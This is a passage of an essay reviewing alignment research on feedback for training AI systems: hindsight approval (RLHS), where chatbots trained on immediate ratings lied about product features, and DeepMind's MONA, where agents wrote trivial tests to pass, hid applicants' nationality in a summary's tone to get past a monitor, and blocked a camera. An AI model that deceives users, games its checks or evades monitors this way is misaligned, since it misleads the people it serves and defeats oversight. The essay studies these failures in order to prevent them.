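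Anthropic says it uses its constitution at various stages of training. Claude also uses the constitution to write training data, including conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. So a model guided by the constitution does some of the judging that users would otherwise do by rating responses.

The advantage of having an outside grader read the conversation is that flattering the user no longer earns reward directly. The grader doesn't share the user's loneliness, anger, or wish for their partner to be in the wrong. If a user asks a shopping assistant to just pick a washing machine, the grader can judge whether that customer would be happy to have left the choice to someone else.

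But the assistant has to guess what the customer would endorse from a few lines of chat, and the grader has to guess from the same lines whether the assistant was right. If both are versions of the same model, they may make the same mistakes. The customer's actual reflection plays no part unless someone asks for it. Training still relies on the chain of approximations that Schulman described, and a written sentence is one of them.

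Similarly, Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation before training and remove the harmful ones. In one version, they gave it written principles. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the versions was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the trained model could still learn to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that passed the check. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

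GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards, and a better one would presumably have caught more. Still, the booking result shows the risk of using a judge that notices lies more easily than unhelpful persuasion. A user talked out of a trip might never find out that the tool had failed, whereas they would eventually have discovered a missing booking.

### Whether the fault lies in haste

The GPT-4o episode seems to me better evidence against quick approval from the person being flattered than against human approval in general, although people who distrust all human approval often cite it. People also discovered the problem, and OpenAI's testers had felt some unease before the launch, when the metrics looked good. The company might have avoided the failure if it had given the testers' judgement more weight than the A/B test.

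Time wasn't the only difference between the testers and ordinary users. The testers knew OpenAI's principles well, and they hadn't come to ChatGPT with a troubled relationship or a business idea they wanted praised. Nobody had trained the model to please them, either, and a judge may be unable to detect problems in a system that has learned to satisfy it. Any of these differences could explain why the testers noticed something. Even then, they only sensed an odd tone and didn't identify the danger.

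The episode supports keeping careful human judgement as a check on a model trained in some other way. It gives much weaker support to training on that judgement, because OpenAI didn't try it. In the closest experiment, by Wen and colleagues, training on predictions of people's unhurried judgements made hurried readers less accurate.

OpenAI first responded by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would probably help with the message that someone regrets the next morning, since the later rating would reflect the regret. It would do little for the person who now believes that their family is spying on them, because that person may remain a very satisfied user for years. A long-term rating could even reward the model for sustaining the belief.

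Sharma and colleagues suggest that the assistant periodically ask users how things are going, and that training signals take long-term outcomes into account. Both would improve on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but neither would measure what users would think after going through the conversation with someone well informed. To find out, a developer could ask a few hundred willing users to rate the same conversation again a month later, half of them with an independent adviser's help. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the gap between immediate and informed judgments closes with time alone. None of the studies here did this, although experimenters have tried a simpler version in which raters see what the advice led to before they judge it.

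## Advice judged after its outcome is shown: the hindsight experiments

Someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has usually not received the product yet. The rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and much of that expectation comes from what the assistant has just told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings goes wrong because an assistant can raise its score by making the customer too optimistic, as well as by giving better advice. They call this excess optimism a "positive illusion", which the assistant creates by inventing or exaggerating good features and playing down bad ones.

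More thought would not help the customer much. If the assistant falsely says that a television has an 8K screen and the customer can't inspect it, thinking longer won't reveal the error. As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose hindsight approval, in which the judge evaluates an action after seeing its real or simulated consequences.

### Two ways to value the same advice

Write *s* for the relevant facts about the world, such as the television's resolution, and *z* for the customer's state of mind after the chat. *EU(s, z)* is the benefit the customer can expect from then on, if the facts are *s* and the customer acts as someone in state *z* would. Liang and colleagues define two values:

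- foresight value = the average of *EU(s, z)* when *s* follows the customer's own beliefs
- hindsight value = the average of *EU(s, z)* when *s* follows a separate world model

Here, a world model predicts, without seeing the conversation, what happens after the customer decides. The customer's state of mind *z* appears in both values because the chat still affects what the customer does. This state of mind also affects what the customer expects to get, but only in the foresight value.

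In an invented example, a customer gains 1 from an 8K screen, loses 1 from any other screen, and gets 0 from buying nothing. The world model gives one screen a 10% chance of being 8K. The assistant says it is 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure, buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. If the assistant had been honest, the customer would have bought nothing, which is worth 0 on both measures. Training on the foresight value therefore favors the lie over honesty, and training on the hindsight value does the reverse.

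Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model is sometimes wrong, because nothing the assistant says can change the world model's errors. That seems right for lying, but the assistant still influences which product the customer buys, and therefore which of those errors affect its rating. If the world model wrongly predicts that every expensive screen lasts for years, an assistant can earn good hindsight ratings by steering people towards expensive screens.

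They also prove a limit on the error caused by showing the judge only part of the future. Suppose rewards vary by at most *R* in each period, and each period counts *γ* times as much as the one before. Letting the judge see only *N* periods ahead then changes the measured difference between two assistants by at most *γᴺ⁺¹R*/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, this limit is 9 at *N* = 0, about 3.1 at *N* = 10 and less than 0.05 at *N* = 50. The result assumes that the judge's choices reflect the true value of what it sees, apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover a judge who sees the consequences and misunderstands them.

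### Selling televisions to a simulated customer

Liang and colleagues turned this into a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), and tested it mainly in an imaginary online shop. The shop offers three options for a product such as a television or a refrigerator, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all of this, but the customer, who has one absolute requirement, can't see the features.

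Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model, and no people took part in the training. The customer asked the chatbot for advice, then bought one of the options or nothing. The world model then generated the outcome, which was whether the purchase met the requirement, and the customer gave an opinion only after seeing it. To produce training data, the customer visited two stores and said which one's service was more satisfactory. In the ordinary version, the customer answered without learning the outcome.

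In one example, the customer needed an 8K television. Options A and C were 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, and its resolution was not specified. The chatbot trained on immediate opinions said that B was also 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended C. In another example, the chatbot trained on immediate opinions falsely claimed that two televisions were 8K, while the one trained on hindsight correctly said that none of the three options was.

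The researchers scored each decision with a fixed rule for what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. In the first example, C would score 1 and A would score 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

The hindsight experiments used two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on 10,000 comparisons for each advice setting. When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate opinions through reinforcement learning, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. When the model learned from opinions given after the outcome was shown, its rating was 0.41 and true utility was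 0.18.

A second training method, which learns directly from the recorded comparisons without a separate model of the ratings, did less damage with immediate opinions (−0.51) and gave the same 0.18 with hindsight. Reinforcement learning may have done more damage because it optimizes harder, repeatedly generating new answers and searching for higher scores, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

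Training on immediate opinions also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses, while training on hindsight opinions improved utility in both settings. In the shop, hindsight worked nearly as well with a less accurate world model. When the researchers simulated the outcomes with the assistant's own small model, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18.

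Some of the effect carried over to unrelated tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate opinions and 0.50 after training on hindsight. It refused to answer requests for private information in 62% of cases before training, 58% after training on immediate opinions and 71% after training on hindsight. Its score on a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, fell only slightly with hindsight, from 0.685 to 0.667.

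### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 Americans recruited online. Each person received one shopping task with a set requirement, asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The study measured regret by whether buyers kept or returned the item afterward.

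| | Trained on immediate opinions | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Customers rated the two chatbots almost the same at the end of the chat, although those who used the first were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The gap of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. If it were real, a company would need roughly 6,200 people per chatbot to detect it reliably, and the worse chatbot would have the higher rating. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

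People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to get better results. The researchers found no significant relationship between ratings and results for the other chatbot, so a company couldn't have found that chatbot's bad conversations by looking for low ratings.

However, asking customers one question after delivery would have revealed the failure, and so would checking the retailer's record of returns, which is an outcome metric. The failure of immediate approval is therefore less alarming in shopping, where the evidence arrives within days, than in advice about a career or a marriage.

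After people learned the outcome, their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate opinions dropped by more than a point. The new information seems to have caused the drop, because people had almost no extra time to reflect. They gave their second rating right after learning the outcome, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes.

The study was smaller than its number of participants suggests, because each version of the chatbot was tested on only ten shopping scenarios, with answers prepared in advance. Participants didn't spend their own money or have to use the products afterward. Still, the differences in utility and regret are large, and they are in the same direction as in the simulation.

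### Where the customer still can't look

Even with hindsight training, 23% regretted their purchase. Liang and colleagues show one case where their method failed in simulation. A customer who couldn't see the prices wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight wrongly said that only A did, and the customer bought it. The utility rule scores this purchase at 770/950, or about 0.81, so the harm was modest. But the customer had no way to discover the mistake, because the dishwasher did have adjustable racks, and the judge never saw option B.

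The researchers call this setup partial hindsight and say it might still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. They also tried oracle hindsight, in which the judge sees all the outcome information, and those ratings matched true utility more closely. A simulation can supply that information, but real customers rarely learn much about the machines they didn't buy.

In the human study, people who bought nothing learned even less than buyers did, because they received no new information before their second rating. A chatbot that wrongly told customers that nothing in the shop would suit them could therefore keep any goodwill it had earned. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the booking assistant that talked users out of travelling exploited much the same lack of feedback.

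True utility also depends on the researchers' choices. Their rule treats a good 4K television as a complete failure if the customer asked for 8K, and it counts a wrong purchase as exactly as bad as an ideal one is good. A real customer might be quite happy with the 4K set, or might care more about how loud the fan is. The hindsight ratings and the regret rate are better evidence on this point because they came from people, but those people were also judging by a requirement assigned to them.

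The outcomes are also unusually simple. A buyer finds out on the first day whether a screen is 8K. It is much harder to simulate whether a washing machine will still work in eight years, and Liang and colleagues accept that situations with several stages and causes that are hard to separate will need a more elaborate method. They also note that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people, which their simulated customer doesn't capture.

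The simulated customer, Llama-3.1-70B, has been only partly checked against people. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the model every time. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But a majority vote hides individual disagreement, and the study compared choices between two stores, not ratings. When simulated customers rated a Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate opinions, most gave it 5 out of 5, while people gave the Llama-3-8B version an average of 3.74. Because the two chatbots differ, this is only weak evidence that real customers may give lower ratings than simulated ones. If they do, the simulation overstates how far training on immediate ratings raises satisfaction.

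People can still misjudge advice after seeing its consequences, as the conspiracy believers in the study by Sharma and colleagues did. A ruined friendship leaves much more room for interpretation than a television that fails to show 8K.

### Follow-up work to October 2026

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, looked more closely at how training on immediate opinions had changed the group's models. It used the cheapest option in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios and varied the chatbot's information about whether that option had the feature the customer wanted. When the chatbot had no such information, the rate of claims that the option had the feature rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the chatbot had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

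The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of their answers to estimate what they "believed". Training left these estimates mostly unchanged but weakened the link between them and what the chatbot told the customer. This supports the original diagnosis, since the chatbot had apparently learned to say whatever raised expectations and hadn't simply become confused.

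The chatbot also made more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, these statements were associated with a fall of 0.89 in the customer's utility, compared with 0.49 before, and they did more harm than unsupported claims. A judge who checks each sentence for accuracy would miss them, but one who sees the outcome would at least know that the customer ended up with the wrong product. The follow-up didn't test the models trained on hindsight, so it supports the diagnosis but adds no evidence that the remedy works. It also reused the earlier models and isn't an independent replication. The RLHS paper appeared in peer-reviewed conference proceedings in July 2026, but no outside group seems to have repeated its 200-person study.

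Other researchers have extended the idea of judging in hindsight, usually with a model as the judge. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses what a real user writes next. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the method shows the model the complaint and checks which words of the original answer become less likely. Training then treats those words as probable mistakes. This replaces the simulated outcome with a real reaction, but it only catches faults that users notice while they are still chatting, so it would miss the false claim about the screen if the customer still believed it.

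*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies a similar method to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. A copy of the model sees the result of an action and reassesses the action. Training then moves the ordinary model, which hasn't seen the result, towards that assessment. The feedback comes from the environment, so nobody has to simulate it, but no person judges whether the result was worth having.

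*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a paper on training models to plan, raises a difficulty that applies to all of these methods. It derives ideas for solving a problem from known solutions, and warns that these ideas may not be suitable targets for a model that has to come up with them before it has seen a solution. Similarly, a judge who knows how a purchase turned out may blame an assistant for a sensible recommendation that went badly, or credit it for a reckless one that happened to work. The hindsight value allows for this by averaging over many possible outcomes, but a real customer sees only one.

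### How much the judgement adds

Hindsight approval mixes the two kinds of proxy, since a judge gives the score but the score depends on a result in the world. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a range of approval signals and notes that when approval depends closely on achieved outcomes, training comes close to ordinary reinforcement learning on those outcomes. The television shop seems to lie near that end of the range, because the judge mainly learns whether the purchase met the requirement.

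A developer who had that information could also leave out the judge and train on it directly, using the utility rule or the rate of returns. Liang and colleagues show that judges do better when they see the outcome. They don't compare those judges with the outcome alone, so their results don't show that training on informed judgement is better than training on the outcome itself.

A judge would add more where no rule captures what matters. A simulated year with a washing machine might include a noisy spin cycle, a low electricity bill and a repair that took three weeks, and people would weigh these differently. Asking people for their judgement after they had seen the whole year would come closer to reflective approval than anything in the shop did, but it would require a far more capable world model. It would also not answer the objection in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025)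 that judging by consequences can teach more capable systems to exploit the judge over several steps.

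## Actions judged before their outcome is known: the MONA experiments

Unlike a shopping assistant that answers one question, a system that works on a project for days takes many actions before anyone scores the result, and an early action can change how people score a later one. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call it multi-step reward hacking when a system earns a high total score through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps.

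Developers usually deal with exploits by noticing them and changing the reward. The DeepMind team wanted a method that would work even when nobody notices the exploit. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the judge gives each action foresight approval, and what happens afterwards doesn't affect training. The idea comes from Christiano's Arthur, but MONA is a training method that people can run and test.

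### What each method rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. Write *sᵢ* for the situation at step *i*, *aᵢ* for the action chosen there and *r* for the reward. Training then looks for the action that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of [γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

with the sum running to the end of the task. The factor *γ*, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. MONA maximizes only

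rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is the judge's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Both methods can produce a system that plans ahead. Under ordinary reinforcement learning the foresight comes from trial and error, so the system can learn plans that nobody understands. Under MONA it comes from the judge.

Suppose a system writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded for the share of those tests it passes. In MONA's coding experiment, the reward for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. The other numbers in this example are invented. The judge gives thorough tests 1.0 and trivial ones 0.8, and the program passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning credits thorough tests with 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80 and trivial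 tests with 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08, so the system learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the tests only with their own reward, 0.10 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so the system learns to write thorough tests even though the judge only slightly prefers them.

The judge can put a lot of work into the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues allow people's ratings, an explanation from the agent, or a whole research project on what an action might lead to. An afternoon of Hugh's reflection would also qualify. The forecast must not use the action's actual consequences, because that would bring back the later rewards that MONA leaves out.

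Developers already reward each step separately, which they call process supervision, but this isn't enough because they usually still train the system to maximize the sum of the rewards. The main MONA experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA identical feedback at each step and varied only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

### What each agent has an incentive to control

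Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper describes the difference using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. This incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to something that counts towards the agent's score.

In the diagram, the action *aᵢ* affects the state *sᵢ*, which affects the next state, and so on to the end. Each state affects the reward at its own step. An ordinary agent's score includes all the later rewards, so when it chooses *aᵢ*, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from step *i* onwards. A MONA agent's score for *aᵢ* includes only *rᴵ* and *rᴬ* at step *i*, so it has a control incentive on those two rewards and on *sᵢ*, but not on any later state or reward.

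The proof consists of following the arrows in the diagram, so the result holds only if the diagram is accurate. The diagram has no arrow from later states to the judge's approval. If the judge waits to see what happens before approving, that arrow exists, and the agent again has a reason to influence later states.

The agent also still has an incentive to control the approval, because it gains by making a bad action look useful to the judge right now. This is most of what worried Turner about approval-directed agents.

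The theorem is about what training rewards, and a trained system may behave differently. In their summary of the work, Farquhar and colleagues warn that a system may have picked up other goals and could choose an action that commits its later selves to them. They also warn that the first step of an exploit might happen to look best for unrelated reasons. They think both are less likely than a system learning an exploit that training directly rewards, but they give no guarantee.

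### Tests written by the system being tested

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but it wasn't told to consider how well the tests covered the problem. The team kept a separate set of good tests as a reference standard. Because the model already solved such problems well, the team told it that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training.

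Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned higher reward than MONA but did worse on the reference tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote reasonable programs, although the ordinary one had begun to write narrower tests. By about 500 steps, it was repeating one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting task, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version kept improving, and its program sorted the list.

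It isn't obvious why MONA avoided the trivial tests, since a trivial test can still be correct. Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, about this in an interview (Filan, 2025). Lindner answered that MONA at least puts no pressure on the model to move towards trivial tests. He also thought that the judge, although told to look at correctness, probably had some preference for more comprehensive tests. The team didn't run a version in which the judge rewarded correctness alone.

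MONA's success here therefore probably depended on the judge slightly disliking the exploit's first step, which is much easier than detecting the exploit. A reviewer who sees the same test ten times may find it odd without working out its purpose, and under MONA a slightly lower rating is enough to discourage it. But if an exploit's first step looked as good as honest work, the result would depend on what the model tended to try first.

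The model sometimes cheated within a single step as well, by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA isn't designed to prevent this. The team discouraged it by penalising long programs, which worked because a program that cheats this way has to list every case.

### Loan decisions and a concealed nationality

In the loan experiment, the outcome metric rewards something the designers don't want. The team generated applications from people with random incomes, expenses, jobs and ages. They labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. Nationality therefore predicts the label perfectly, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

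The agent, the same Gemini model, first summarized each application. A monitor, also a Gemini model, read the summary and lowered the reward for any mention of nationality, even an indirect one. The agent then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only its own summary, and received +1 for matching the label and −1 otherwise. An agent that ignores nationality can match the label at most 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

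MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored nearly perfectly, which should be impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. The team then changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed.

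The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably when she earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but warned that an English teacher with the same figures had very little left over. Each summary could pass for a cautious assessment, so a judge would have little reason to suspect bias without comparing the two.

The monitor seems to have mattered less than the design suggests. In one run, the team accidentally reversed its sign, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality and still encoded it in the tone. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

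The task also happened to suit MONA. Nothing rewarded the agent for including useful information in its summaries, so they might have been useless. Lindner told Filan that the applications contained only about five to ten relevant facts and that the summaries had no length limit, so the model mostly repeated everything. He expected MONA to perform somewhat worse with long applications and short summaries. He also thought that stronger training might lead the agent to detect traces of nationality left in a summary by accident, since MONA does reward detecting them in the second step.

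### The box and the camera

The third experiment takes place in a small grid, where an agent pushes boxes towards a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects that a box has fallen in. If the agent blocks the camera's view with one of the boxes, it can push in both and earn a point for each.

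The team could vary the optimization horizon and the quality of the judge's forecast, both of which were hard to vary with language models. The optimization horizon is the number of steps ahead that training takes into account, and it ranged from 1 for MONA to the full 50. To vary the forecast's quality, they built a perfect forecast from an agent that does the task as intended, then added random errors of different sizes.

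With a perfect forecast and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from positions where this took few steps. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without learning to block it.

The same contrast appeared when the team trained a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* analysed the released data and found that the ordinary agent gamed the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases and never gamed the camera. When the team started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA training taught it to push in a single box instead.

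Noisy forecasts did less harm than Lindner had expected. When the errors were large, a one-step agent often failed at the task, but a longer horizon compensated for the errors. He told Filan that a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave the intended behaviour, while shorter horizons left the agent incompetent and longer ones led it to block the camera.

This is encouraging, with two reservations. The agent that coped with bad forecasts looked several steps ahead, so it was no longer fully short-sighted. The team could also see how far ahead an agent could look before gaming began, while a developer facing an unknown exploit would have to guess a safe horizon.

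The errors in the grid experiment were also random, which Lindner called a fairly benign kind of mistake. Random errors rarely favour the whole sequence of moves that an exploit needs. Wen and colleagues' reviewers consistently erred in favour of programs that looked right, and the grid experiment didn't test a judge with that kind of bias.

Looking further ahead doesn't always bring better results. Lindner described a choice between two paths, the first with rewards of roughly 1, −10 and 100 and the second with −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets 91 in total. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the first path again. Because of cases like this, the team found no satisfactory set of assumptions under which they could prove how performance trades off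 against safety as an agent looks further ahead.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The team also tried a version of the loan experiment in which the judge checked each summary by seeing what happened next. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent's training was still short-sighted, so it couldn't coordinate with its later self. But it again learned to game the score by slanting its summaries, because a gloomy tone made the frozen model reject the applicant.

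Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the judge to ask whether the action would help if the judge had to finish the task alone, but this rules out any plan the judge couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better for the judge to ask how useful the action looks if the agent continues the task, without seeing what the agent does next. Simulating the rest of the task gives up much of the protection, and scoring what really happens gives up all of it.

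Delegating the forecast to someone cleverer is also risky. If the judge used a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, some traders might notice the summary's slanted tone and correctly predict a high score. The judge would then approve the summary without knowing that the slant was the reason for the prediction.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had made a related objection to short-sighted training in 2020. He argued that a judge who imagines a future can be wrong about how good it is, and will then reward steps towards it. Filan pointed out that knowing more therefore doesn't always make a judge safer. A judge who doesn't foresee the high score has no reason to approve of the exploit's first step. One who foresees the score but not how the agent will get it may approve, and one who foresees both will disapprove. Lindner agreed, though he thought judges who foresee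 only the score would be uncommon outside cases like the prediction market.

This matters for reflective approval because a person who thinks longer usually gets better at predicting results. After an afternoon of thought, Hugh could realize that a business plan will make money but still not see that the profit depends on deceiving someone. More reflection would then make his approval worse until he also understood the method. Telling judges to disapprove of any success they can't explain would help, but they would also reject some good plans.

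### The dispute with hindsight training

Liang and colleagues found that judges gave a better training signal once they had seen the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues describe such hindsight feedback as a remedy for sycophancy, which happens within a single step, but say it can allow multi-step gaming again, and cite their loan result as an example. For future systems more capable than people, they prefer foresight approval. They concede that MONA itself does nothing about sycophancy, and would deal with it by other means, such as giving the judge AI assistance.

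The two findings are compatible because they concern different weaknesses. Customers in the television shop lacked information, so a lie could change what they bought, but it couldn't make a bad purchase look good afterwards. In the loan task, the decision maker read the agent's summary before deciding the outcome, so the agent could influence the result that determined its approval.

The two experiments tested different situations. The shop chatbot had no later step to prepare for, and nobody in the MONA experiments believed a false claim about a product. The loan result is also weaker evidence against human hindsight than it may seem, because the approval was just the score for the decision and no person looked at the outcomes. A person who compared the summaries and saw the decisions might have noticed the bias, but one who learned only that the loans had been repaid probably wouldn't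 have.

Suppose the retailer's assistant serves a customer for a year, recommending a washing machine, answering questions, handling complaints and finally asking for a rating. That rating reflects breakdowns that no judge could have predicted on the day of the sale. Training on that rating would also reward the assistant for persuading the customer in the first month that a loud spin cycle is normal, or for talking them out of reporting a fault two months later. MONA would reward neither step unless the judge thought at the time that it was good service, but MONA alone would never teach the assistant which machines break down.

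Some of what the shoppers learned in hindsight was available beforehand. A foresight judge with the chatbot's list of product features would have caught a false claim about the screen before anyone bought the product. Hindsight is most useful for facts that nobody could have known at the time of purchase, such as whether the motor lasts.

A judge can also be shown an action's immediate result without waiting for the final outcome. In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, said he would do this for an agent using a computer. He thought it was safe and expected it to prevent many silly mistakes. If the agent were making a booking, for example, the judge would see that a click had opened the wrong page but wouldn't wait to see how the booking turned out. How long a judge can safely wait depends on what the agent could do to the evidence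 in the meantime.

Ordinary chatbot training on ratings is already close to MONA, as Lindner told Filan, because developers typically optimize one response at a time. So the flattery and misleading arguments in the chat and code studies mostly arose under training that already worked this way. Optimizing one response at a time gives little protection when the whole exploit fits inside one reply.

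MONA relies on single steps being easier to judge and less dangerous, since one step offers fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation. Lindner recommends the largest step in which the system can't do irreversible harm, such as an hour of an agent's work instead of a day. But reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study approved nearly half of the faulty programs after ten minutes with each. So a single step may be easier to judge than a month's work but still too hard for the available judge.

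### Strategies nobody would have foreseen

Training with MONA means giving up plans that work very well for reasons no judge could see in advance. The MONA paper gives the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first and later turned out to be excellent. In Go, winning is a perfect proxy for good play, so a strategy that wins is good even if nobody understands it. When the proxy is imperfect, a strategy that nobody understands may score well only because the proxy no longer matches the real goal.

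Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the example showed such a large drawback of MONA. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and many of the strange openings that Go programs introduced make sense to people after about ten further moves. A panel of strong players might have approved of some of them. Lindner agreed that this was plausible, because people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had. He said he finds it far easier to judge research proposals than to come up with them.

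The paper also proves a modest lower limit on performance. If the forecast is the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, whereas an agent that perfectly imitates the expert can only match them. The proof doesn't show how much better MONA would do. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, but the team hasn't run the experiment.

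The MONA authors advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025. Shah wrote in the discussion that there was not yet much serious reward hacking, and that MONA will often lower the measured reward. The later findings on coding models make his first claim harder to defend, although MONA wouldn't stop cheating that fits into a single program.

### Learned approval and other follow-ups

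Real judges are less reliable than a forecast built from an agent that already behaves as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, published in March 2026 by Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that forecast with one learned from examples. One simple model predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted how likely it was to lead to gaming. The approval for a move was the first probability minus the second.

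In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never gamed the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether the method is safe or the approval signal was too weak to teach the agent much. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task as intended, or it might learn to cheat.

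The learned forecast also used examples of gaming to predict gaming. MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can recognise the exploit, so even a successful version of this experiment would not test MONA's central claim. A closer test would train the forecast only on people's opinions of which moves seem useful.

Heath confirmed the main result using the original team's released data, but did not independently repeat the full training. The original team also ran an experiment in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, but they settled into ordinary bidding under both methods, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

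Lindner told Filan in 2025 that he most wanted to see MONA tested in realistic settings, where the aim is to build the best possible agent for a task. He thought this had become easier since the team began, because language models had improved at long tasks. By then the core team had moved on to other work. It's unclear whether anyone has since tested MONA on a stronger language model. The published results with language models come from two-step tasks that the designers built to make gaming easy to see.

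## What formal models say about when a proxy breaks

The experiments on feeds, code, chat and shopping each tested one proxy on one kind of task, so they can't show how well their results generalize. Researchers have also studied proxies more generally, by proving theorems about simple models and by fitting curves to controlled training runs. They almost never mention human reflection, but their results are still relevant to the choice between considered judgement and sales figures, because each result rests on assumptions that may fit one better than the other.

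### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four effects with different causes.

The mildest kind of failure is regressional. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, whatever scores highest is usually both good and lucky. A retailer that picks the best of fifty versions of its assistant by a week's sales will partly be selecting for a lucky week. If it asks careful customers to rate them instead, it will partly be selecting for generous reviewers. Either way, the winner is probably better than average but not as good as its score. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that nobody using an inexact measure can avoid this.

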